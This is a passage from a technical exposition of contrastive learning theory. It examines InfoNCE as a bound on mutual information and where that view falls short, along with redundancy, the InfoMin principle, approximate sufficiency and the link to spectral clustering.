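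$$L^* \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\log\left(1 + \frac{k}{r(x,x^+)}\right) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\log\frac{k+1}{r(x,x^+)} = \log(k+1) - I(x;x^+).$$

The approximation makes this proof invalid. Because the logarithm is concave, replacing the sum by its average can only raise the expression, so the true loss may lie below the middle term. The next inequality then doesn't establish that $L^*$ is at least the final expression. (That inequality also fails for individual pairs with $r < 1$, though it holds on average.) The conclusion is still correct for the four views with one negative, where the true minimum is 0.507, the approximation is 0.576 and the final expression is 0.320. *MInCo* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from images, still reproduces this derivation.

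Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof without the approximation. The change-of-measure inequality from PAC-Bayes theory, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log\mathbb{E}_P[e^\varphi]$, leads to the same result. Let $Q$ be the true distribution of a training tuple, and let $P$ be the distribution it would have if the positive were independent of the anchor, like the negatives. The two differ only in the positive pair, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = I(x;x^+)$. Now take

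$$\varphi = \log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)}}{\frac{1}{k+1}\left(e^{s(x,x^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(x,x_j^-)}\right)},$$

where $s$ is the score, $f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau$ in SimCLR. Its average under $Q$ is $\log(k+1) - L(f)$. Under $P$ the positive is just one more random candidate, so $e^\varphi$ has the same average whichever candidate we put in the numerator. The $k+1$ versions always add up to $k+1$, so each averages exactly 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Hence

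$$I(x;x^+) \;\ge\; \log(k+1) - L(f).$$

This bound holds for every encoder, score, temperature and number of negatives, provided the negatives are independent of the anchor and of one another. The right-hand side is the InfoNCE estimate of the mutual information. It is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the two representations, which cannot exceed $I(x;x^+)$ because encoding the views cannot increase the information they share.

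### The ceiling

A cross-entropy cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log(k+1)$, where $k+1$ is the number of candidates. With 250 candidates, the limit is 5.52 nats. If a photograph can always be identified from a view of it, two views of an ImageNet photograph share at least $\log(1.28\text{ million}) \approx 14.1$ nats of information. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the mutual information between views of natural images is likely to exceed the limit, and *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the limit as a reason why performance can depend on batch size.

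Unit vectors lower the ceiling further, because they keep the loss above zero. With 250 candidates, the estimate is at most 1.00 nats at $\tau = 1$ and 4.55 at $\tau = 0.2$. The CIFAR-10 networks that van Elst and Ghoshdastidar certified had estimates of 0.58 nats at $\tau = 1$ and 2.81 at $\tau = 0.2$. The photographs and augmentations were the same at both temperatures, so the estimate changed because of the temperature and not because the views shared more information.

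The estimate falls short even when the true value is at or below the ceiling. Suppose an anchor's partner is equally likely to be any item in one quarter of the dataset, so that the two share $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats of information. With four candidates the ceiling is also 1.39, but the best possible estimate is 0.92. With 64 candidates the best estimate is 1.36. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best InfoNCE estimate equals a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays below the mutual information for any finite number of candidates. The paper also gives a formula for how high the estimate can go. When the true value is 1.39 nats, the formula gives limits of 0.83 for 4 candidates and 1.34 for 64. The best estimates in the example exceed both limits, so the formula cannot be right as stated,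 though the estimate does always fall short of the true value.

The ceiling can also slow training. As the estimate nears $\log(k+1)$, the positive takes almost all the softmax weight and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, add that in low-precision arithmetic, rounding errors swamp the remaining gradient. Their alternative loss leaves the positive out of the denominator and rescales the result, so that the hardest negatives always contribute to the gradient. It consistently outperformed InfoNCE in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

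### Could a better estimator certify more?

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that a sample can guarantee only a small amount of mutual information. If a method takes $n \geq 50$ pairs and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then that bound is at most $2\log n + 5$ with probability at least 0.96.

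The reason resembles the birthday problem. A sample of $n$ items with no repeats could come from an enormous population, or from one of only a few times $n^2$ items, where repeats are also unlikely. The smaller population has entropy of at most about $2\log n$ plus a constant, and mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the sample, so a method that is reliable for every distribution must allow for the smaller population.

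With one pair from each of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, the most mutual information any method can certify is 33 nats. Certifying 100 bits, or 69 nats, would take more than 90 trillion pairs. With all $n$ pairs in one batch, the InfoNCE estimate can reach at most $\log n$, which is within a small factor of the limit for any guaranteed method.

The theorem limits only estimates that come with a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound but produced realistic values on real data. The theorem also does not rule out mutual information as a training objective, because a bound can be far too low and still rise when the encoder improves, though whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

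### Encoders that cannot change the information

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, ran such experiments on MNIST. They cut each handwritten digit into a top half and a bottom half and trained an encoder for each half to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between the two representations. They fitted a linear classifier to the representation of the top half. A linear classifier applied to the raw pixels of the top half is about 85% accurate, and small networks trained on those pixels with labels reach about 94%. The batches held 128 pairs, so the InfoNCE estimate could not exceed 4.85 nats. They compared InfoNCE with the NWJ estimator (named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), which has no such ceiling but is noisier.

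In one experiment the encoders were RealNVP networks, which are invertible and so lose no information about the input, whatever their weights. Training therefore could not change the true mutual information between the encoded halves of the image. Yet the estimated mutual information and the classification accuracy both rose during training, and the accuracy exceeded that of a classifier trained on raw pixels.

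Tschannen and colleagues then trained the same architecture to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier. The classifier did significantly worse on the encoder's output than on raw pixels, although the encoder was still invertible and so preserved all the information. They compare this with lossless compression. A PNG file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its bits.

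These invertible encoders all maximise mutual information, but their InfoNCE losses differ. They are therefore a counterexample to a lemma in *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026), which states that minimising InfoNCE is equivalent to maximising mutual information.

Tschannen and colleagues also trained an encoder that could be invertible or not, starting close to the identity function, which keeps all the information. They added the same faint random noise to both halves, making it part of what the halves shared, so that any loss of information would count. During training the encoder became steadily harder to invert, because it shrank some directions of the input far more than others, while the estimate of mutual information and the accuracy both rose. Training was therefore moving away from an encoder that already had the maximum information.

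### Tighter estimates and worse features

A more flexible critic, the function that scores a pair of representations, can bring the estimate closer to the true mutual information. If higher mutual information were the reason contrastive features are good, a more flexible critic should also lead to better features. Tschannen and colleagues compared three critics on identical encoders: a bilinear critic, $z^\top W z'$; a separable critic, which passes each representation through its own small network and takes the dot product of the outputs; and a joint critic, which feeds both representations into one small network. The separable and joint critics each had about 40,000 parameters.

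The joint critic gave the highest NWJ estimate of mutual information, but a classifier trained on its representations was barely more accurate than one trained on raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the lowest estimate and the most accurate classifier. This comparison uses NWJ because all three critics came close to the estimator's upper limit with InfoNCE, but the ranking by accuracy was similar under both estimators.

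They also held the mutual information estimate fixed and varied the encoder. They trained a convolutional network with 220,000 parameters and a fully connected one with 238,000 until their estimates matched a target of 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional network was clearly more accurate at both targets. The two architectures do equally well when trained with labels, so the difference comes from what each learns from the contrastive objective.

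The bound's assumptions also often fail in practice. If the negatives in a batch are related to the anchor, the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues showed this with pairs of numbers that shared only 0.02 nats overall. All pairs in a batch had a common offset, and apart from it the two numbers in each pair were strongly correlated. The InfoNCE estimate exceeded the true value for these batches but stayed below it when the pairs were independent.

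Related negatives may nevertheless produce better features. In the original speech experiments, van den Oord and colleagues classified speech sounds with 65.5% accuracy when the negatives came from the anchor's own speaker and 64.6% when they came from a mixture of speakers. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when they used the mixture but excluded the anchor's own recording. The sampling that gave this worst result was also the closest to the bound's assumptions, because independent draws from a large collection would almost never come from the anchor's recording.

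Experiments on half-digits with small networks are a narrow test, but later work supports the same conclusion. Ryu and colleagues changed InfoNCE so that it estimates mutual information much more accurately. Ordinary InfoNCE leaves a factor undetermined for each anchor. They fixed this factor by adding training examples in which none of the candidates is the positive and giving the classifier "none of them" as an extra option. The new loss gave the most accurate estimates in their comparison but did not improve performance on downstream tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning benefits from the structure of the learned density ratio, which also appears in other accounts of contrastive learning.

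### The case for limited critics

A defender of the information account can reply that these experiments vary the wrong quantity, and that the relevant one is the information a simple classifier can use. A simple critic, such as a bilinear one, roughly measures this because it detects only what the encoder has represented in a simple form. A flexible critic can detect the shared information even when the encoder represents it in a complicated form, so training with one gives the encoder little pressure to simplify it.

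The four-view example shows the effect in one dimension. Each view has a position $z$ on a line, each pair has the score $w\,z\,z'$ with the best possible $w$, and the number of negatives grows without limit.

| Positions of views 1, 2, 3, 4 | Information kept (nats) | InfoNCE estimate (nats) | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 0.374 | 0.029 | 75% |
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.374 | 0.239 | 100% |
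| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 100% |

The estimate is highest for the encoder that keeps the least information, because this critic can use all the information that encoder keeps. A fully flexible critic would give 0.374 for both of the first two encoders, so its estimates would not distinguish the separable arrangement from the tangled one.

This reply explains the results well, but it changes the theory. It attributes the results mainly to the critic and the encoder, and mutual information only sets an upper limit. Tschannen and colleagues suggest dropping mutual information in favour of metric learning, which aims directly for a space where related items are close. With one shared encoder and a dot-product critic, InfoNCE is the same as an older metric-learning loss, up to a constant. A dot product is a natural choice for metric learning but a poor one for estimating mutual information.

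Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, make a broader case for the information account. They start from the change-of-measure inequality, written as a lower bound on the information between two representations:

$$I(z;z') \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}[s(z,z')] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[e^{s(z,z')}\big].$$

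Every method in their survey raises the first term by making positive pairs agree. SimCLR handles the second term with negatives. Barlow Twins and VICReg replace the second term with penalties on the features, and Sabby and colleagues derive the Barlow Twins loss by expanding that term to second order and making further approximations. BYOL and SimSiam also use no negatives, but they omit the second term and rely on a small extra network and on holding one branch of the encoder fixed while the other learns. Sabby and colleagues interpret this as maximising the bound over one branch at a time.

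Their proof that such alternating updates improve the bound assumes that the first term is concave in the encoder's weights and that the second changes slowly. They acknowledge that concavity does not hold globally for deep networks. Simple algorithms built from the derivation performed competitively with existing ones. The derivation also helps explain why so many losses have similar parts, but it does not explain why one encoder is more useful than another that keeps the same information.

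### InfoNCE as a probabilistic model

*InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder* (Aitchison and Ganev, 2021) looks for a quantity that InfoNCE matches more closely than it matches mutual information. A variational autoencoder models each input as generated from a hidden variable. It has an encoder from inputs to hidden variables, a decoder in the other direction, and a prior distribution over the hidden variables. Training raises a lower bound on the evidence, the probability that the model assigns to the data.

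In their version, the hidden variables are the representations $z$ and $z'$ of two views, and the prior $P(z,z')$ states how the representations of a pair should relate. They define the decoder from the encoder by Bayes' rule, using the unknown true distribution of the data. Nobody could compute this decoder, but it affects the objective only through a constant. If $Q(z,z')$ is the actual distribution of the encoded pairs, the average log evidence for a deterministic encoder is

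$$I(z;z') - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z,z')\,\|\,P(z,z')\big) + \text{constant}.$$

If the prior can take any form, the best choice is $P = Q$, which makes the KL penalty zero and the objective equal to the mutual information. If the prior gives $z'$ a probability proportional to its overall frequency times $e^{s(z,z')}$, the objective equals the InfoNCE estimate with infinitely many negatives, up to the constant. Limiting the critic therefore amounts to assuming something about how pairs relate, and the KL penalty measures how far the actual pairs depart from that assumption. In the table above, the penalty is the difference between the information and the estimate. It is 0.345 nats for the tangled arrangement, 0.135 for the evenly spaced one in the right order, and zero for the encoder that merges each class.

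On this reading, the critic should fit the data. Aitchison and Ganev tested the idea on a video of three moving balls, with adjacent frames as positive pairs and the balls' positions as the target. A bilinear critic failed to recover the positions, but a critic that decreases with the squared distance between $z$ and $z'$ succeeded. The bilinear critic can reward large coordinates as much as close ones, whereas each ball's positions in adjacent frames are only close. For unit vectors the two critics are nearly equivalent, because $\|z-z'\|^2 = 2 - 2z^\top z'$, so SimCLR's critic already builds in the assumption that positive pairs lie close together. If the goal were only to maximise mutual information, scaling vectors to unit length would make little sense, because it can discard information but not add any.

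The evidence still depends on a model that changes with the encoder, and high evidence does not guarantee accurate classification. The prior has to suit the later task as well as the data.

Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, propose a more structured model in which a hidden variable $y$ determines the content that related views share, such as the object in a photograph. Each view has its own representation $z$, drawn from a cluster specific to $y$, and its position within the cluster encodes style, such as orientation or colour. The bound on the evidence contains a term that pulls the representations of related views together and a reconstruction term that requires each view to be recoverable from its own representation.

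Contrastive losses have no decoder, and Bizeul and colleagues argue that these losses replace reconstruction with a term that spreads out the representations as a whole. Together with the pull towards each cluster, this term produces an expression that looks like mutual information, but they treat the resemblance as a by-product. They also argue that without reconstruction, nothing keeps the views within a cluster apart, so the encoder loses information about style.

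To test this, they trained the model with its reconstruction term and called it SimVAE. With a small nonlinear classifier on top, it beat SimCLR on MNIST (98.4% against 97.2%), on Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing (82.1% against 74.9%), and at recognising gender in photographs of celebrities (95.6% against 93.7%). It was also better at predicting hair colour, which SimCLR's colour changes encourage an encoder to ignore, and this supports their prediction about style. On CIFAR-10, which contains natural images of objects, SimVAE reached only 51.8%, compared with 67.4% for SimCLR, which discards style, and 36.8% for the best of the other autoencoders. Bizeul and colleagues attribute SimVAE's gap to SimCLR to the difficulty of modelling complex images.

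## What information should the two views share?

The experiments in the last section count against the idea that more mutual information means better features. They are consistent with a more careful version of that idea, in which the kind of information the views share matters more than the amount. Two random alterations of a dog photograph may differ in framing, colour and sharpness, but both still show a dog. An encoder that keeps whatever the views share will therefore keep the information that the photograph shows a dog. On this account, the choice of augmentations explains much of why contrastive learning works, because it determines which differences between photographs the encoder should ignore.

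### Redundant views

Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, state the assumption in terms of information. Let $x$ and $x^+$ be the two views and $y$ the label in a later task. The views are redundant for that task if anyone who has seen $x^+$ learns little more about the label from $x$:

$$I(x;y\mid x^+) \le \varepsilon.$$

Now suppose that the representation $z = f(x)$ keeps all the information that the views share, so that $I(z;x^+) = I(x;x^+)$. Then

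$$I(z;y) \;\ge\; I(x;y) - \varepsilon.$$

The proof needs only the chain rule, by which the information about a pair of variables is the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first. Because $z$ is a function of $x$, the label information that the encoder loses is $I(x;y\mid z)$, and

$$I(x;y\mid z) \;\le\; I(x;x^+,y\mid z) \;=\; I(x;x^+\mid z) + I(x;y\mid x^+,z).$$

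The first term on the right is the shared information that the encoder loses, which is zero here. The second is at most $I(x;y\mid x^+)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. By the same argument, an imperfect encoder that loses $\eta$ nats of shared information loses at most $\eta + \varepsilon$ nats about the label. The published proof by Tsai and colleagues relies on a stronger condition, under which the views are independent given the label, but the chain rule makes that condition unnecessary.

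In the four-view example, let $y$ be the class of the first view. The partner has the same class 90% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ is the entropy of a 90:10 coin, 0.325 nats. The first view contains $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats of information about its class, so by the theorem the encoder keeps at least 0.368 nats.

Redundancy is a weaker assumption than the conditional independence in the latent-class model. Two crops of one dog photograph are not conditionally independent, but they are redundant if each shows enough of the dog to identify it. Redundancy fails when an augmentation is too drastic, for instance when heavy noise hides the object in one view.

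Tsai and colleagues tested the account on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their positive pairs were drawings of the same character by different people, so the views shared the character but not the handwriting. These features generalised much better to new characters than features trained on two alterations of a single drawing. However, building the pairs this way requires character labels.

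### From redundancy to a linear probe

Like the rest of the information account, the theorem cannot rule out an invertible encoder that tangles the classes beyond the reach of a linear probe. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, avoid this by measuring redundancy as prediction error. For a numerical label $y$, let

$$\varepsilon_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,x^+])^2\big],\qquad \varepsilon_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x^+]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,x^+])^2\big].$$

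Each is the extra squared error from predicting with one view instead of both. Consider a roundabout way to predict $y$ from $x$. First work out which partners $x$ is likely to have, then average the predictions that those partners would give:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x^+]\,\big|\,x\,\big].$$

The mean squared difference between $\mu(x)$ and the best prediction from both views is at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2})^2$. This follows from the triangle inequality, with $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ as the intermediate point. The root-mean-square distance between $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ and the best prediction from both views is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$ by definition. The distance between $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ and $\mu(x)$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$, because averaging over partners cannot increase a mean squared error.

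The roundabout prediction is useful because it is linear in the density ratios that contrastive training estimates:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,r(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}[y\mid x^+ = x']\,\big],$$

where $x'$ is a view drawn independently of $x$. So if we fix a random set of views as landmarks and represent $x$ by its density ratios with them, a linear function of that representation approximates $\mu(x)$. The squared error of the approximation falls in inverse proportion to the number of landmarks. The ratios do not depend on $y$, so one representation serves every task for which the views are redundant.

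With all four views of the example as landmarks, view 1 becomes the vector (2, 1.6, 0.2, 0.2). If we label the classes +1 and −1, then $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.36$, so the theorem bounds the squared error by 0.36. The actual predictions are 0.64 for views 1 and 2 and −0.64 for views 3 and 4, which all have the right sign and give a squared error of 0.13.

Practitioners do not use landmarks, so Tosh and colleagues also study encoders whose dot product equals the density ratio. If a hidden variable with ten possible values accounts for all the dependence between the views, ten dimensions are enough for these encoders. When training is imperfect, they bound the squared distance between $\mu(x)$ and the best linear prediction by $\mathbb{E}[y^2]\,(1+r_{\max})^4$ times the excess contrastive loss, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest density ratio. The factor $(1+r_{\max})^4$ is 81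 for the four views. For 50,000 photographs whose views never coincide, $r_{\max}$ is 50,000 and the factor is about $6\times10^{18}$.

The results also do not transfer directly to SimCLR. SimCLR's dot product, divided by the temperature, models the logarithm of the ratio, so a linear function of $f(x)$ is not a linear function of the ratios. InfoNCE determines the ratios only up to a factor for each anchor, whereas the loss in these theorems determines them fully because it classifies single pairs as real or fake.

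### The InfoMin principle

Redundancy sets a minimum for what the views should share. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, add that they should share nothing else. Under their InfoMin principle, each view must keep everything the original photograph $\bar x$ reveals about the label, and the best pair is the one that meets this condition with the least mutual information between its views.

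The minimum has a simple form. If $x$ already contains all the label information, then $x^+$ adds none, and the chain rule gives

$$I(x;x^+) = I(x^+;y) + I(x;x^+\mid y) \;\ge\; I(\bar x;y).$$

Equality holds when the views are independent given the label. The ideal views are therefore those the latent-class model assumes, and constructing them would more or less require knowing the labels.

Ordinary augmentation is far from this ideal. Identifying one of CIFAR-10's ten classes requires $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats, but two views that each identify their photograph among the 50,000 used for training share at least 10.8 nats. SimCLR works well anyway, so the principle is more useful as a guide to adjusting augmentation than as a description of successful training.

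Tian and colleagues tested this by varying how they made the views and plotting probe accuracy against the InfoNCE estimate of mutual information. In one experiment the views were two 64-pixel patches from a high-resolution photograph, with the second shifted by between 64 and 384 pixels both across and down. As the shift grew, the estimate fell, while accuracy on two other sets of photographs rose until the shift reached 128 pixels and then declined. They found the same inverted U on ImageNet when they varied the strength of colour changes or the minimum crop size. The best colour setting was the one SimCLR already used. The best minimum crop size was 20% of the image, and using the usual 8% instead lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point when the network had a nonlinear projection head.

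Another experiment showed that the amount of shared information is not enough to predict accuracy. One view was a blurred photograph and the other was the fine detail that blurring had removed. The estimated mutual information between them was highest at a blur width of 0.7. Blurring more reduced the estimate, while accuracy rose until the width reached 1.0 and then fell. Blurring less reduced both. Two pairs of views can therefore have the same estimated mutual information and give different accuracies.

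In 2020, a ResNet-50 trained with a stronger mix of augmentations based on the principle reached 73.0% on the ImageNet probe, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. This supports the advice, although the two methods also differed in other parts of training.

### What goes wrong at each end

When the views share too little, training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the information the task needs. When they share too much, the theory predicts milder harm, because the classifier has to learn from its labelled examples to ignore the irrelevant features. Tian and colleagues found much greater harm in an experiment with artificial videos. They placed a moving handwritten digit over a photograph, controlled which of three factors the views shared, and then trained linear probes for each factor. Guessing gives an error of 90% for the digit and for the background.

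| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Error in digit's position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

When the views shared the background as well as the digit, the digit error rose from 16.8% to 88.2%. This does not contradict the theorem of Tsai and colleagues, which concerns an encoder that keeps all the shared information, because the trained encoder kept only part of it. One explanation is the ceiling on the InfoNCE estimate. Once the background identifies the partner, the digit can hardly reduce the loss further. Some features are probably also easier to learn than others. When the views shared both digit and position, the encoder learned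 the digit but represented position no better than when they shared only the digit.

The best views therefore depend on the task. Tian and colleagues trained a network to produce new colour channels as views, using 5,000 labelled images to ensure that each view kept information about the class. This raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0% when the network started from ordinary red, green and blue channels, but only from 86.6% to 87.0% when it started from a colour system that separates brightness from hue. Without labels, the network tended to remove too much information. Another option is to use more than two views of each item. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that two-view methods rely on each pair sharing the information needed to predict the target, whereas a larger set of views may contain more of that information in total.

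### Approximate sufficiency

In statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it retains everything the data reveal about some unknown quantity. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an approximate version of this idea for CLIP, according to Lin and Mei's *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025). For CLIP, the data are an image and the unknown quantity is its caption, or the reverse. Oko and colleagues showed that the encoders with the lowest training loss are approximately sufficient. These encoders also adapt efficiently to several tasks involving images and text, provided that the images and text come from a particular hierarchical model.

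Lin and Mei extend the theory to SimCLR, where the unknown quantity is the other view. An encoder's loss of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{Suff}(f) = I(x;x^+) - I(f(x);x^+) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x^+\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(x^+\mid f(x))\big)\Big].$$

The first form is the shared information that the encoder loses. The second measures how much worse we can predict the partner from the representation than from the view itself. In the four-view example, an encoder that merges view 1 with view 2 and view 3 with view 4 has a sufficiency loss of 0.0056 nats.

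A third form of the definition connects sufficiency to training. With unlimited negatives, and leaving aside the constant $\log(k+1)$, the lowest contrastive risk that any scoring function can reach is $-I(x;x^+)$. If the function depends on $x$ only through $f(x)$, the lowest is $-I(f(x);x^+)$. The encoder's risk is at least this second value, so it exceeds the first by at least $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$. Bringing the risk close to the first value therefore makes the encoder nearly sufficient.

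For an encoder trained on $n$ pairs in batches of $m$, Lin and Mei bound $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$ by $1 + c/m$ times the sum of a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the excess risk of the best encoder in the class, so larger batches do not weaken the bound. However, the proof assumes that every exponentiated score and every density ratio lies between $1/B$ and $B$. The constants grow as a power of $B$, which is at least 22,000 for unit vectors at $\tau = 0.1$. The lower limit on the density ratio also requires any two views to have some chance of forming a pair, which is false if each view could have come from only one photograph.

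The downstream result concerns a target $h_\star(\bar x)$ that depends on the original photograph. It needs one more quantity, the augmentation error, which measures how much altering the photograph changes the target:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{aug}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_\star(x)-h_\star(\bar x))^2\big].$$

If the target lies between $-b$ and $b$, some function $h$ of the representation satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(f(x))-h_\star(\bar x))^2\big] \;\le\; c\left(b^2\sqrt{\mathrm{Suff}(f)} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}\right).$$

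The argument resembles that of Tosh and colleagues. We infer the likely partners from $f(x)$ and average the predictions they give. Pinsker's inequality, which also underlies the retrieval guarantee of Li and colleagues, shows that replacing $x$ by $f(x)$ changes that average by at most $b\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Squaring this before averaging over $x$ gives a better bound than the published one, because the right-hand side becomes $4b^2\,\mathrm{Suff}(f) + 8\varepsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}$, with no square root.

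The function $h$ need not be linear, so an invertible encoder that tangles the classes still has a perfect sufficiency score. In an example about the topics of two-word documents, Lin and Mei consider only linear classifiers, so they have to replace $\mathrm{Suff}(f)$ with the excess contrastive risk, which does depend on where the encoder places its points. The bounds are also far from practical use. In the same example, with ten topics, a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on the excess risk falls to 1 only after about $10^{26}$ training pairs.

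### A task that depends on colour

Suppose that half the cars in a collection are red and half are blue, that augmentation repaints each view red or blue at random, and that the later task is to name the car's original colour. Informally, the redundancy assumption fails, because neither view is enough to predict the label, but the formal versions hold exactly. The views contain no information about the original colour, so $I(x;y\mid x^+)$ is zero, and the theorem of Tsai and colleagues guarantees only that the encoder keeps at least zero nats of information about it. In the version of Tosh and colleagues, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are also zero, so the linear probe is guaranteed to match the best prediction from both views, but that prediction is no better than chance.

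Both definitions compare one view with two views and never with the original photograph. The InfoMin condition includes the original, and it rules out this augmentation because the photograph contains 0.69 nats about the colour and each view contains none. The problem also shows up in Lin and Mei's theory. With the colours labelled +1 and −1, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}$ is 2, which is larger than the squared error of 1 from always predicting 0.

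A real encoder may keep colour information even without a guarantee that it will. SimCLR changes colours by random amounts, so its views may still share some colour information. The projection head may also remove colour information that the encoder keeps, as it did with the angle in SimCLR's rotation test. Even when the views in the video experiment shared only the digit's position, the digit classification error was 57.9%, well below the 90% expected from guessing.

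Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that linear regression could recover the settings of the augmentations from ordinary contrastive representations. They added a penalty on how fast the representation changes as those settings vary. Linear regression could no longer recover the settings, and performance improved on their downstream tasks, which did not depend on what the augmentations changed. The same penalty would probably remove the information a classifier needs to name the colour of a car.

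## In what sense is contrastive learning spectral clustering?

The theories in the last section consider what two views of one photograph have in common, but augmentation also links different photographs. Photographs of two different cars, each cropped to a wheel, can look almost the same, and each car has other views that resemble views of other cars. Chains of such links might connect all the cars in a collection while rarely connecting cars to dogs. An algorithm that finds well-connected groups in a network could then recover the classes from the positive pairs, without labels.

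Spectral clustering is a standard algorithm for this job. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021), HaoChen, Wei and colleagues designed a contrastive loss whose minimiser is the solution that spectral clustering would compute. For InfoNCE the connection is looser, and claims of equivalence depend on what counts as spectral clustering.

### The augmentation graph

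Each node of the augmentation graph is a view, and the weight of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is $p(x,x')$, the probability that a random positive pair consists of those two views. The weights at node $x$ add up to $p(x)$, the probability of that view. The graph is too large to write down because it contains every view of every photograph that could occur.

Its normalised adjacency matrix has the entries

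$$A(x,x') = \frac{p(x,x')}{\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}}.$$

The eigenvalues $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots$ of this matrix lie between 0 and 1, and the largest is always 1. Dividing each entry of the $i$-th eigenvector by $\sqrt{p(x)}$ gives a function $\psi_i$ on views, called an eigenfunction, with the property

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_i(x^+)\mid x\big] = \gamma_i\,\psi_i(x).$$

The expected value of $\psi_i$ at a random partner of a view is therefore $\gamma_i$ times its value at the view itself. If $\gamma_i$ is close to 1, $\psi_i$ hardly changes along a chain of positive pairs.

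In the four-view example every view has probability 1/4, and $A$ is the table of partner probabilities itself. It has these eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, up to scale:

| Eigenvalue | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The top eigenfunction is constant and the next one separates the classes. The other two distinguish views within a class, and they shrink almost to zero in one step.

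Ordinary spectral clustering computes the top few eigenvectors of such a matrix, uses each node's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates, and groups the points with a simple method such as k-means. With two eigenvectors, views 1 and 2 map to one point and views 3 and 4 to another.

### From a matrix to a loss

This procedure needs the whole matrix and gives no coordinates for a view that is missing from it. HaoChen and colleagues replaced the table of coordinates with a neural network. They started from the problem of approximating $A$ by a matrix of rank $d$,

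$$\min_{F}\; \sum_{x,x'} \big(A(x,x') - u_x^\top u_{x'}\big)^2,$$

where $u_x$ is the row of $F$ that belongs to view $x$. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best $F$ consists of the top $d$ eigenvectors, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$, up to a rotation. Now write $u_x = \sqrt{p(x)}\,f(x)$ and expand the square:

$$\sum_{x,x'}\left[\frac{p(x,x')^2}{p(x)p(x')} - 2\,p(x,x')\,f(x)^\top f(x') + p(x)p(x')\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2\right].$$

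The encoder does not affect the first term. The second is an average over positive pairs, and the third is an average over pairs of independent views. What remains is the spectral contrastive loss,

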